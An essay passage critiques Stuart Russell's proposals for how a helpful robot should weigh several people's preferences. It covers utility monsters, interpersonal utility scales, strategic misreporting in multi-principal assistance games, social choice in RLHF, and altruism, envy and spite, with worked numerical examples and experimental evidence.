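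That is a fair reply to Nozick's extreme case, but a milder monster still causes trouble. The man with a *k* of 10 ends up with 71 units of utility against 0.7 for each of the others, which is a hundred times as much rather than millions of times. His life needn't be good, since his share depends only on how much he gains from more food. If we subtract 1,000 from his utility, he becomes the most miserable person in the group, and Robbie still gives him half the food. *Negative Utility Monsters* proposes a monster of this kind, who starts out very badly off, because there is no plausible cap on how bad suffering can be in total. This makes him easier to imagine, but it also makes the sacrifice less outrageous, since many people would give up half their dinner to end somebody's agony.

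### Rats and digital minds

Utilitarians might answer that there are no utility monsters, people who experience pleasure and pain far more intensely than others. Russell doubts that this answer is enough, because humans are in a sense utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria. He says this is why public policy pays little attention to what rats and bacteria prefer. If utility scales differ between species, he reasons, they may differ between people too.

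People's neglect of rats is poor evidence about the scale of rats' experiences, though. People may neglect rats because they are a nuisance and can't complain. People have also neglected slaves and foreigners, whose pain was no smaller than their own. Nozick points out that some animal experiences must outweigh some human ones, and compares an animal burned alive with a mildly annoyed person. Suppose a rat feels everything at a thousandth of human intensity, and that burning to death causes a human 100,000 units of suffering and mild annoyance causes 1. Burning to death would then cause the rat 100 units, as much as the mild annoyance of 100 people. A smaller scale would justify giving rats less weight, but probably not as little as they get.

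Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that utility monsters could exist as software. Digital minds might be cheap to make, and might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time. Shulman and Bostrom think that because there are several such routes, it is more likely that at least one will produce utility monsters. They add that rejecting utilitarianism gives people only limited protection, because these minds could also have stronger claims to state aid and scarce resources under other moral views.

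*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper confuses one being who outweighs a human with many beings who do so together. If a computer runs a thousand ordinary minds on one household's electricity, each mind's utility has an ordinary scale, and the problem is population size. Comparing scales matters when a single mind gains ten times as much as a human from the same electricity. Russell's machines would ignore both cases because their only objective is to realise human preferences. But that excludes digital minds by definition, without showing that they matter less.

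### Russell's remedies

Russell's bluntest suggestion is to say "Tough luck!" and assume that everyone has the same scale, even if they don't. In note 17 he cites John Isbell for one such scale, which gives immediate death a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life a utility of 1. Robbie could then use gambles to place everything else on that scale. If Alice is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the happiest life and a 30 percent chance of immediate death, her present life has a utility of 0.7.

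This rule removes the monster's advantage by shrinking his range to the same size as everyone else's, but it also distorts ordinary comparisons. Suppose the gap between death and the happiest life is really 1,000 units for Alice, who is twenty, and 100 for Bob, who is ninety. A headache lowers either person's utility by 1 unit. After rescaling, the loss is 0.001 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, so Robbie would rather give headaches to nine people like Alice than to Bob. Somebody might defend this as fair on the grounds that each person's life as a whole should count equally, but the rule would then be a moral choice rather than a way to measure who really gains more.

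Russell suggests trying to compare people's utility by measuring dopamine levels or the electrical activity of neurons related to pleasure and pain. If Alice's and Bob's brains respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, and both smile and smack their lips, he finds it odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times more. This is a good argument against huge hidden differences between similar people. It is less helpful when the readings differ, because a dopamine response twice as large might mean twice the enjoyment, ten times the enjoyment or no difference at all. Researchers could settle that only by comparing the feelings themselves, which is the original problem. The readings also miss much of what people want, since Harriet's brain would show plenty of pain on Everest and she would still choose to be there.

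Russell also suggests using time as a common currency, for example by asking how many extra minutes people would wait in an airport departure lounge for a lollipop. If Alice would wait ten minutes and Bob five, Robbie could count her lollipop as worth twice as much as his. Time is fairer than money because everyone has roughly the same amount of it, but waiting is worse for some people than for others. If Bob is hurrying to a sick parent and each minute is three times as bad for him as for Alice, his five minutes are equivalent to fifteen of hers. Waiting times don't solve Jevons's problem either, because multiplying all of Alice's feelings by 1,000 would also multiply her boredom, and she would still wait ten minutes.

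Russell expects machines to begin with broad guesses about people's scales and improve them by observation, perhaps combined with neuroscience. Choices alone can't improve the guesses, because a perfectly consistent Alice would choose the same way on any scale. Robbie needs an assumption that connects behaviour with intensity, and a common one is that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In one version, someone picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference in utility. If Alice's lollipop is worth 1 and her pinprick −1, *d* is 2 and she picks the lollipop 88 percent of the time. If they are worth 10 and −10, she almost always picks it. But a careful person with mild feelings would look just like a careless person with strong ones, so Robbie would also have to know how careless each person is.

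Averaging over the guesses creates another difficulty. Suppose Robbie thinks Alice's scale is equally likely to be ten times Bob's or a tenth of it. If he measures in Bob's lollipops, Alice's lollipop is worth (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05 on average, so Alice should get it. If he measures in Alice's lollipops, Bob's is also worth 5.05 on average, so Bob should get it. Robbie needs a unit that doesn't depend on either of them before he can average, and Russell doesn't say where it would come from. The problem is less serious if the scales can't differ much. If neither can be more than 1.5 times the other, the average is at most 1.08 in either unit.

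### Why it pays to exaggerate

People may also know that Robbie is watching. If their behaviour determines how much their wishes count, they can gain by acting as though they care more than they do.

Russell and his colleagues studied this in two papers from 2020. An assistance game is a model of a robot that helps a person while it is still learning what she wants. With one person, the robot and the person have the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, where the robot aims for the highest total utility while each person wants the most for herself. A sequel with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) develops a remedy for this conflict.

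Suppose a robot will keep a shared room at the average of the temperatures that Alice and Bob choose while it watches. Alice wants 20 degrees and Bob wants 24, so if both are honest they get 22. Bob can get his 24 by setting the thermostat to 28. Alice can then get her 20 by setting it to 12, and the robot learns very little about what either of them wants. The sequel derives the same kind of strategy for a widely used family of learning methods, which match the average features of everyone's demonstrations. A computer can work out the best misleading demonstration very quickly, so the difficulty of finding one doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

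The first paper adapts a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. The adapted version applies when a demonstration matters little to the person giving it compared with what the robot does afterwards. If the robot's rule leaves nothing to chance, and each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either the robot can produce only two possible outcomes or one person decides everything.

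Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people and a robot on a 5 by 6 grid. The robot infers what to aim for from the paths both people walk. The squares have three features, which the second person values at 0.9, 1 and 0. She does best by walking a path that honestly reflects her values when the first person cares only about the first feature, but when the first person cares only about the third, she does better with a different path that shifts the robot's goal towards what she wants. So the incentive to mislead the robot depended on how much the two people disagreed.

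One way to discourage people from lying about their preferences is to have the robot learn from behaviour that has real consequences for them. Bob could pretend to prefer 28 degrees only by living at that temperature while the robot watches, which would make him uncomfortable. The sequel calls this arrangement "collegial" when people get enough of their rewards through their own work. If rewards are whole numbers no higher than *M*, it proves that nobody gains by lying when people weight their own demonstrations more than *M* times as heavily as the robot's later actions. Smaller weights also reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter has reason to act strategically under a third of her possible preferences when the demonstration has no consequences for her, but under only a ninth when it matters as much to her as the outcome. In the sequel's grid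 simulation, the strategic person became honest once the weight passed 100, and total welfare rose significantly.

This cure suits a robot that watches people for a long time and then helps them briefly. But Robbie might learn for a month and then serve for twenty years, so people could gain far more than they lose by lying for that month.

Even honest demonstrations wouldn't be enough, because they show what people like best but not how much they like it. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Each person's values add up to 1, which the first paper's main model assumes of everyone. This puts people on a common scale from the start, much as Isbell's rule does, but it works against people who are easy to please.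 Someone who likes four out of five options equally gets 0.25 for each, while someone who likes only one gets 1 for it.

Designers can also prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of preferences, nobody gains by lying if the system settles each question by counting which side people favour. One such rule lets a randomly chosen person decide. This rule can lose nearly all of the possible welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the paper's real data, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

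### What training on human comparisons leaves out

Developers of language models commonly collect votes of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of utility from answer A, and 40 people each gain 5 from answer B. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, although B gives 200 units in total and A gives 60.

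In a 2024 paper, Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others argued that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work on this approach in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, standard training ranks answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This ranking is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

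People's mistakes can still reveal some information about intensity. By the formula above, someone who gains 1 from A votes for it 73 percent of the time, while someone who gains 5 from B votes for B 99 percent of the time. A gets only 44 percent of the votes, so B wins after all. But this effect is limited, because nobody can vote for B more than 100 percent of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 percent of people gain 1 from an option and 30 percent lose a much larger amount. The option still gets 51 percent of the votes however large that loss is, so standard training favours it.

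Aouad and his co-authors propose a different training objective, which is to predict as many individual comparisons correctly as possible. In simulations with digital stand-ins for real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. However, its guarantee holds only if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, which rules out a small group with intense feelings on one side. In the 70–30 example, it would make the same mistake as standard training.

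Halpern and colleagues explain that, under the usual models of how people choose, no method can reliably find the answer with the highest total from these votes alone, even when there are only two answers. Two populations can vote identically and have different totals. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one would help, because under certain assumptions it reveals how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population. Response times also carry some information about how strongly people feel, but to compare people this way, developers would have to know whether Alice answers faster than Bob because she cares more or because she is quicker at everything.

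## Preferences about other people's welfare

Even if Robbie could put Alice's and Bob's utilities on a common scale, some of Alice's preferences would be about Bob. Russell notes that Adam Smith, whom people often cite in defence of selfishness, began his first book with people's concern for others. Russell gives a small model of this concern on page 228 of *Human Compatible*.

Russell splits each person's preferences in two. Intrinsic well-being, *w*, covers a person's own shelter, warmth, safety and so on, apart from anything they feel about other people's lives. A caring factor, *C*, is the weight that one person's utility puts on another's intrinsic well-being. For Alice and Bob:

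U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA·w_A

If C_AB is 0.5, Alice will give up as much as half a unit of her own well-being to give Bob one unit. If it is zero she is selfish, and if it is negative she gains when he suffers. Adding the two lines gives the total that Robbie maximises:

U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA)·w_A + (1 + C_AB)·w_B

So a person's well-being counts once for herself and again, in part, for each person who cares about her. If a singer has a million fans who each have a caring factor of 0.001 towards her, Robbie gives her well-being 1,001 times the weight of a person nobody cares about. This makes her a kind of utility monster, even though she enjoys things no more than anyone else.

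Alice cares here about Bob's well-being rather than his utility, for a reason given in note 27. If his utility depends on hers and hers on his, the definitions are circular. This causes no problem when both factors are 0.5. But if both are 2 and each person has a well-being of 1, the only solution gives each a utility of −1, which implies that they are miserable even though they live well and care greatly about each other.

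Some economists think people give for the "warm glow" of giving. Russell assumes that people really care about other people's welfare, but says robots should keep in mind that they may want the glow instead. Bob's motive would change what Robbie does, because if Bob wants the glow, he gets nothing when Robbie helps Alice for him.

### Would kind Bob refuse a larger share?

Suppose Robbie has 10 units of food to divide, and *x* units give either person a well-being of √*x*. Alice is selfish (C_AB = 0) and Bob is kind (C_BA = 0.5). Robbie therefore maximises 1.5·w_A + w_B, which means giving Alice 1.5² = 2.25 times as much food as Bob.

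| Division | Alice's food | Bob's food | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbie's choice | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2.63 | 3.07 | 5.70 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| Bob's favourite | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 3.54 | 4.95 |

Bob gets less than half as much food as Alice because he is nicer, yet his utility is higher. Russell expects readers to find this unfair. He answers on page 229 that Bob would be at peace with the result and would even resist any transfer from Alice because it would make him less happy overall.

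In this example that is wrong. At Robbie's choice, moving a tiny amount of food from one person to the other leaves the total utility unchanged, since otherwise Robbie could do better. Moving it to Bob lowers Alice's utility, so it must raise Bob's by the same amount. Giving him another 0.1 units lowers her utility and raises his by about 0.019 each. He would keep accepting food until he had 8 units. The same argument applies whenever Alice is selfish and Robbie's choice gives both people some food. Bob could therefore object because he would like more to eat, without the resentment of Alice that Russell suggests.

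Russell's claim can hold if Alice gets everything. Suppose each unit of food adds one unit of well-being, however much a person already has, and Alice is Bob's newborn daughter, with C_BA = 2. Robbie gives her all 10 units, which gives Bob a utility of 20. Taking one unit for himself would lower it to 19, so he doesn't. If C_BA were 0.5, Robbie would still give Alice everything, but taking one unit would raise Bob's utility from 5 to 5.5. Bob has to care more about Alice than about himself, which Russell's example of a newborn implicitly assumes.

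Robbie's choice differs from Bob's because Bob weighs Alice's well-being at C_BA and Robbie weighs it at 1 + C_BA. Robbie therefore always gives Alice more, and leaves Bob with less, than Bob would choose. Bob can correct for this by pretending that his caring factor is −0.5. If Robbie believes him and counts the negative factor, Robbie will weigh Alice's well-being at 0.5 and choose Bob's favourite division. A robot that learns from behaviour would so give kind people a reason to act spitefully.

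### When people want others to do worse

Russell uses "negative altruism" for a negative caring factor, which means that Alice gets some satisfaction from Bob being worse off. She would be pleased if Bob's food rotted, whereas someone who was merely greedy would take the food because they wanted to eat it.

Suppose three people each have a caring factor of −0.5 towards Bob, and he is indifferent to them. His well-being then has a weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If Robbie takes one unit from him, Bob loses 1 and the others gain 0.5 each, so the total rises by 0.5. Robbie should therefore harm Bob even though nobody receives what he loses. Even weak hatred can have this effect if enough people share it, which is alarming for any unpopular minority. A thousand people with a factor of only −0.002 would bring Bob's weight down to −1.

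Harsanyi avoided this by leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. Russell had already refused to count a sadistic owner's wishes, and he agrees that designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales" against such preferences.

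Excluding malicious preferences fits badly with preference autonomy and with Russell's remark, nine pages earlier, that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be. He could say that Robbie still respects everyone's wishes about their own lives. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but the ban on malice is then a separate moral rule that doesn't follow from adding up preferences.

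Revenge is a harder case than sadism because the wish to see wrongdoers suffer helps enforce social norms. Russell proposes in note 30 that deterrence could serve the same purpose. Robbie would weigh the harm to the person punished against the benefit to everyone else, and ignore the victim's satisfaction at the punishment.

### Does kindness count twice?

In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, his term for preferences about what other people get, even when they are kind. Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people would swim, fifty would go to the theatre, and each would gain 1 unit, so the theatre wins by 50 to 40. If another twenty people, who would use neither, admire swimmers and each want the pool with a strength of 1, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin thought this unfair to the theatregoers, because the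 swimmers' interests count once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'.

Harsanyi came to a similar view. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he insists that people have truly altruistic desires, and that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness rather than their own. Yet in a note to the paper he says that the social total should leave out all external preferences. A father's wish for his daughter to do well is part of his own utility, but it would not give Robbie more reason to help her.

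Ignoring all external preferences is a simpler rule than ignoring only malicious ones, and it excludes more preferences. It would exclude the wishes of the million believers in the earlier example, whose religion required a killing. The believers might bear the victim no ill will, in which case a robot that ignored only malice would still count their wishes.

But the earlier replies about unequal splits and secret organ theft would also fail under the wider rule, because both depend on counting people's preferences about what happens to others.

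The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, proposes something in between. Suppose one person is selfish and the other is kind, caring about him with a factor of 0.5, as Bob does about Alice. In one outcome the selfish person has a well-being of 2 and the kind person 7, and in another they have 6 and 2. The first outcome has the higher total well-being, 9 against 8, but the second has the higher total utility, 11 against 10, because the selfish person's well-being counts one and a half times. Ng prefers the first outcome. The kind person does too, since her own utility is 8 there and 5 in the second, so maximizing total utility, which counts her kindness, leads to the outcome she likes less.

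Ng would still count the feelings that other people's lives cause, but not concern that goes beyond feeling. He imagines a lottery that decides which of two people must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. He thinks most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. That grief lowers the relatives' own well-being, so including it doesn't count anyone twice.

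To show that such concern exists, Ng describes a devil who makes you choose between two buttons. The first gives you a slightly more blissful life and sends everyone else to hell, while the second gives you slightly less bliss and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't spoil your bliss. Ng expects most people to press the second button, although it makes them less happy.

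Ng's rule handles the pool and the lottery well, but Russell can't simply adopt it, because Ng concludes that happiness is what ultimately matters, while Russell wants machines to satisfy preferences whether or not they concern anyone's feelings. If Bob cares about what happens to his daughter after his death, Ng's rule counts her welfare but not his wish. That may be the right result, since her welfare already counts in full, but Robbie would still ignore one of the things Bob wants most.

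### Envy and pride

Russell thinks most negative altruism comes from envy and pride rather than sadism. An envious Alice is unhappy when Bob is better off than she is, and a proud Alice is happy when she is better off than Bob. In note 31 he adds both to her utility, with an envy coefficient *E* and a pride coefficient *P*:

U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

which is the same as

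U_A = (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C_AB − E − P)·w_B

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight Alice puts on Bob, just as malice would. They also increase the weight she puts on herself.

If everyone is equally envious and proud, the total is unaffected. Suppose *E* + *P* is 0.4 for both Alice and Bob, and neither cares about the other. Alice's utility is 1.4·w_A − 0.4·w_B, Bob's is 1.4·w_B − 0.4·w_A, and the sum is w_A + w_B. The total is distorted when people differ in envy or pride. If only Alice is envious, the sum becomes 1.4·w_A + 0.6·w_B, so Robbie gives her welfare more than twice the weight of Bob's because she envies him.

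Robbie could try to remove the envy before adding up utilities, but he would first have to detect it. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5, and her envy and pride total 0.4. Her utility is then 1.4·w_A + 0.1·w_B. Dividing by 1.4 gives about w_A + 0.07·w_B, which leads to the same choices. So she behaves like someone with a caring factor of about 0.07 and no envy.

How Robbie divides the food depends on how he interprets Alice's preferences. Suppose she shares the 10 units with a selfish Bob. If Robbie decides that she gives Bob's welfare a weight of 0.5 and ignores her envy and pride, he gives her 3.1 units. If he counts her envy and pride as well, he gives her 6.2. If he decides instead that the weight is 0.07, he gives her 4.7.

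More observation might help, because people are more complicated than the formula. Suppose Alice envies Bob when he is ahead but takes no pride in being ahead herself. She will be generous when she has more than he does and stingy when she has less, so Robbie can learn something by watching her in both positions. This pattern is weaker evidence of envy than it looks, because someone who simply believes in equality would also give more when ahead. Russell also says that envy usually attaches to what people can see, such as status and possessions, so if Alice becomes kinder when she can't see Bob's new car, that is some evidence of envy.

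In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch gave the name "positional goods" to things that people value partly because others have less of them or a worse version. Russell's examples include a car, a house, an accent and an Olympic medal. Position is zero-sum, since Alice can't move ahead of Bob without putting him behind, and competing for it can leave everyone worse off. Suppose buying a grander car takes 2 units of well-being from its buyer in extra work, while being ahead adds 3 and being behind subtracts 3. If Bob hasn't bought one, Alice gains 1 by buying. If he has, buying cuts her loss from 3 to 2. So both buy, neither gets ahead, and each loses 2. Two loyal robots would help their owners reach this outcome, while a utilitarian Robbie would try to prevent it, whether or not he counted their envy.

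Russell hesitates to ignore pride and envy altogether because he worries that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. Social identity theorists hold that people's self-esteem also depends on the standing of the groups they belong to, from nations to football supporters. If Robbie gave no weight to relative position, he would disregard a runner's wish to win a race rather than come fourth in the same time.

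### Experiments on spite and status

Russell says that negative altruism is far more common than one might expect. His evidence is a story from the development economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and a child, but said he was fairly happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. One farmer's remark, which may have been a bitter joke, can't show how common the attitude is.

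Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested this with real money. They put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four at Warwick University. The subjects first placed bets, and the two in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet got larger stakes and a gift. This left the favoured subjects with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each subject could then pay to destroy the others' money, anonymously and with no possible profit, at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound destroyed.

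Of these subjects, 62.5 percent destroyed some of the others' money, and subjects lost an average of 48.7 percent of their earnings this way. A higher price didn't reduce the number of people who destroyed money, though they destroyed less at 25 pence. Misunderstanding explains little of this, because the share who destroyed money hardly changed when Zizzo and Oswald left out people who seemed confused.

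The motives were less clear. The unfavoured subjects targeted money from the unearned advantage much more than money from bets. Favoured subjects did the opposite, and Zizzo and Oswald suspect these subjects were retaliating in advance because they expected to lose money. Envy in Russell's formula depends only on how much better off the other person is, so it can't explain why the source of the money mattered. At least part of the destruction looks like a protest against unfairness. If Robbie discarded it as envy, he would be discarding a moral complaint that many people would think he should consider.

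The design may also exaggerate spite, since subjects could destroy other people's money but couldn't add to it. Zizzo and Oswald compare their result with three earlier estimates of how many people are selfish, altruistic or spiteful. One implies that at most 7 percent would destroy money in this experiment, another 34.5 percent and the third 86 percent. Because these estimates vary so widely, Russell's "far more common" is hard to check, and the answer probably depends heavily on the situation.

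Surveys suggest that many people care about their relative position, at least in hypothetical choices. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their income to earn more than others. Under Russell's formula, Alice would make this choice if her envy and pride total more than 0.4, assuming that well-being rises in proportion to income and that she doesn't care about others. Far fewer people made the equivalent choice about holidays.

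*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes such findings, arguing that the survey evidence is wrong and that people's behaviour shows more interest in real than in relative income. Many migrants, for instance, leave a respectable position at home for a better-paid but low-ranking job in a richer country. But they may compare themselves with the neighbours they left behind, in which case both their real and their relative income have risen.
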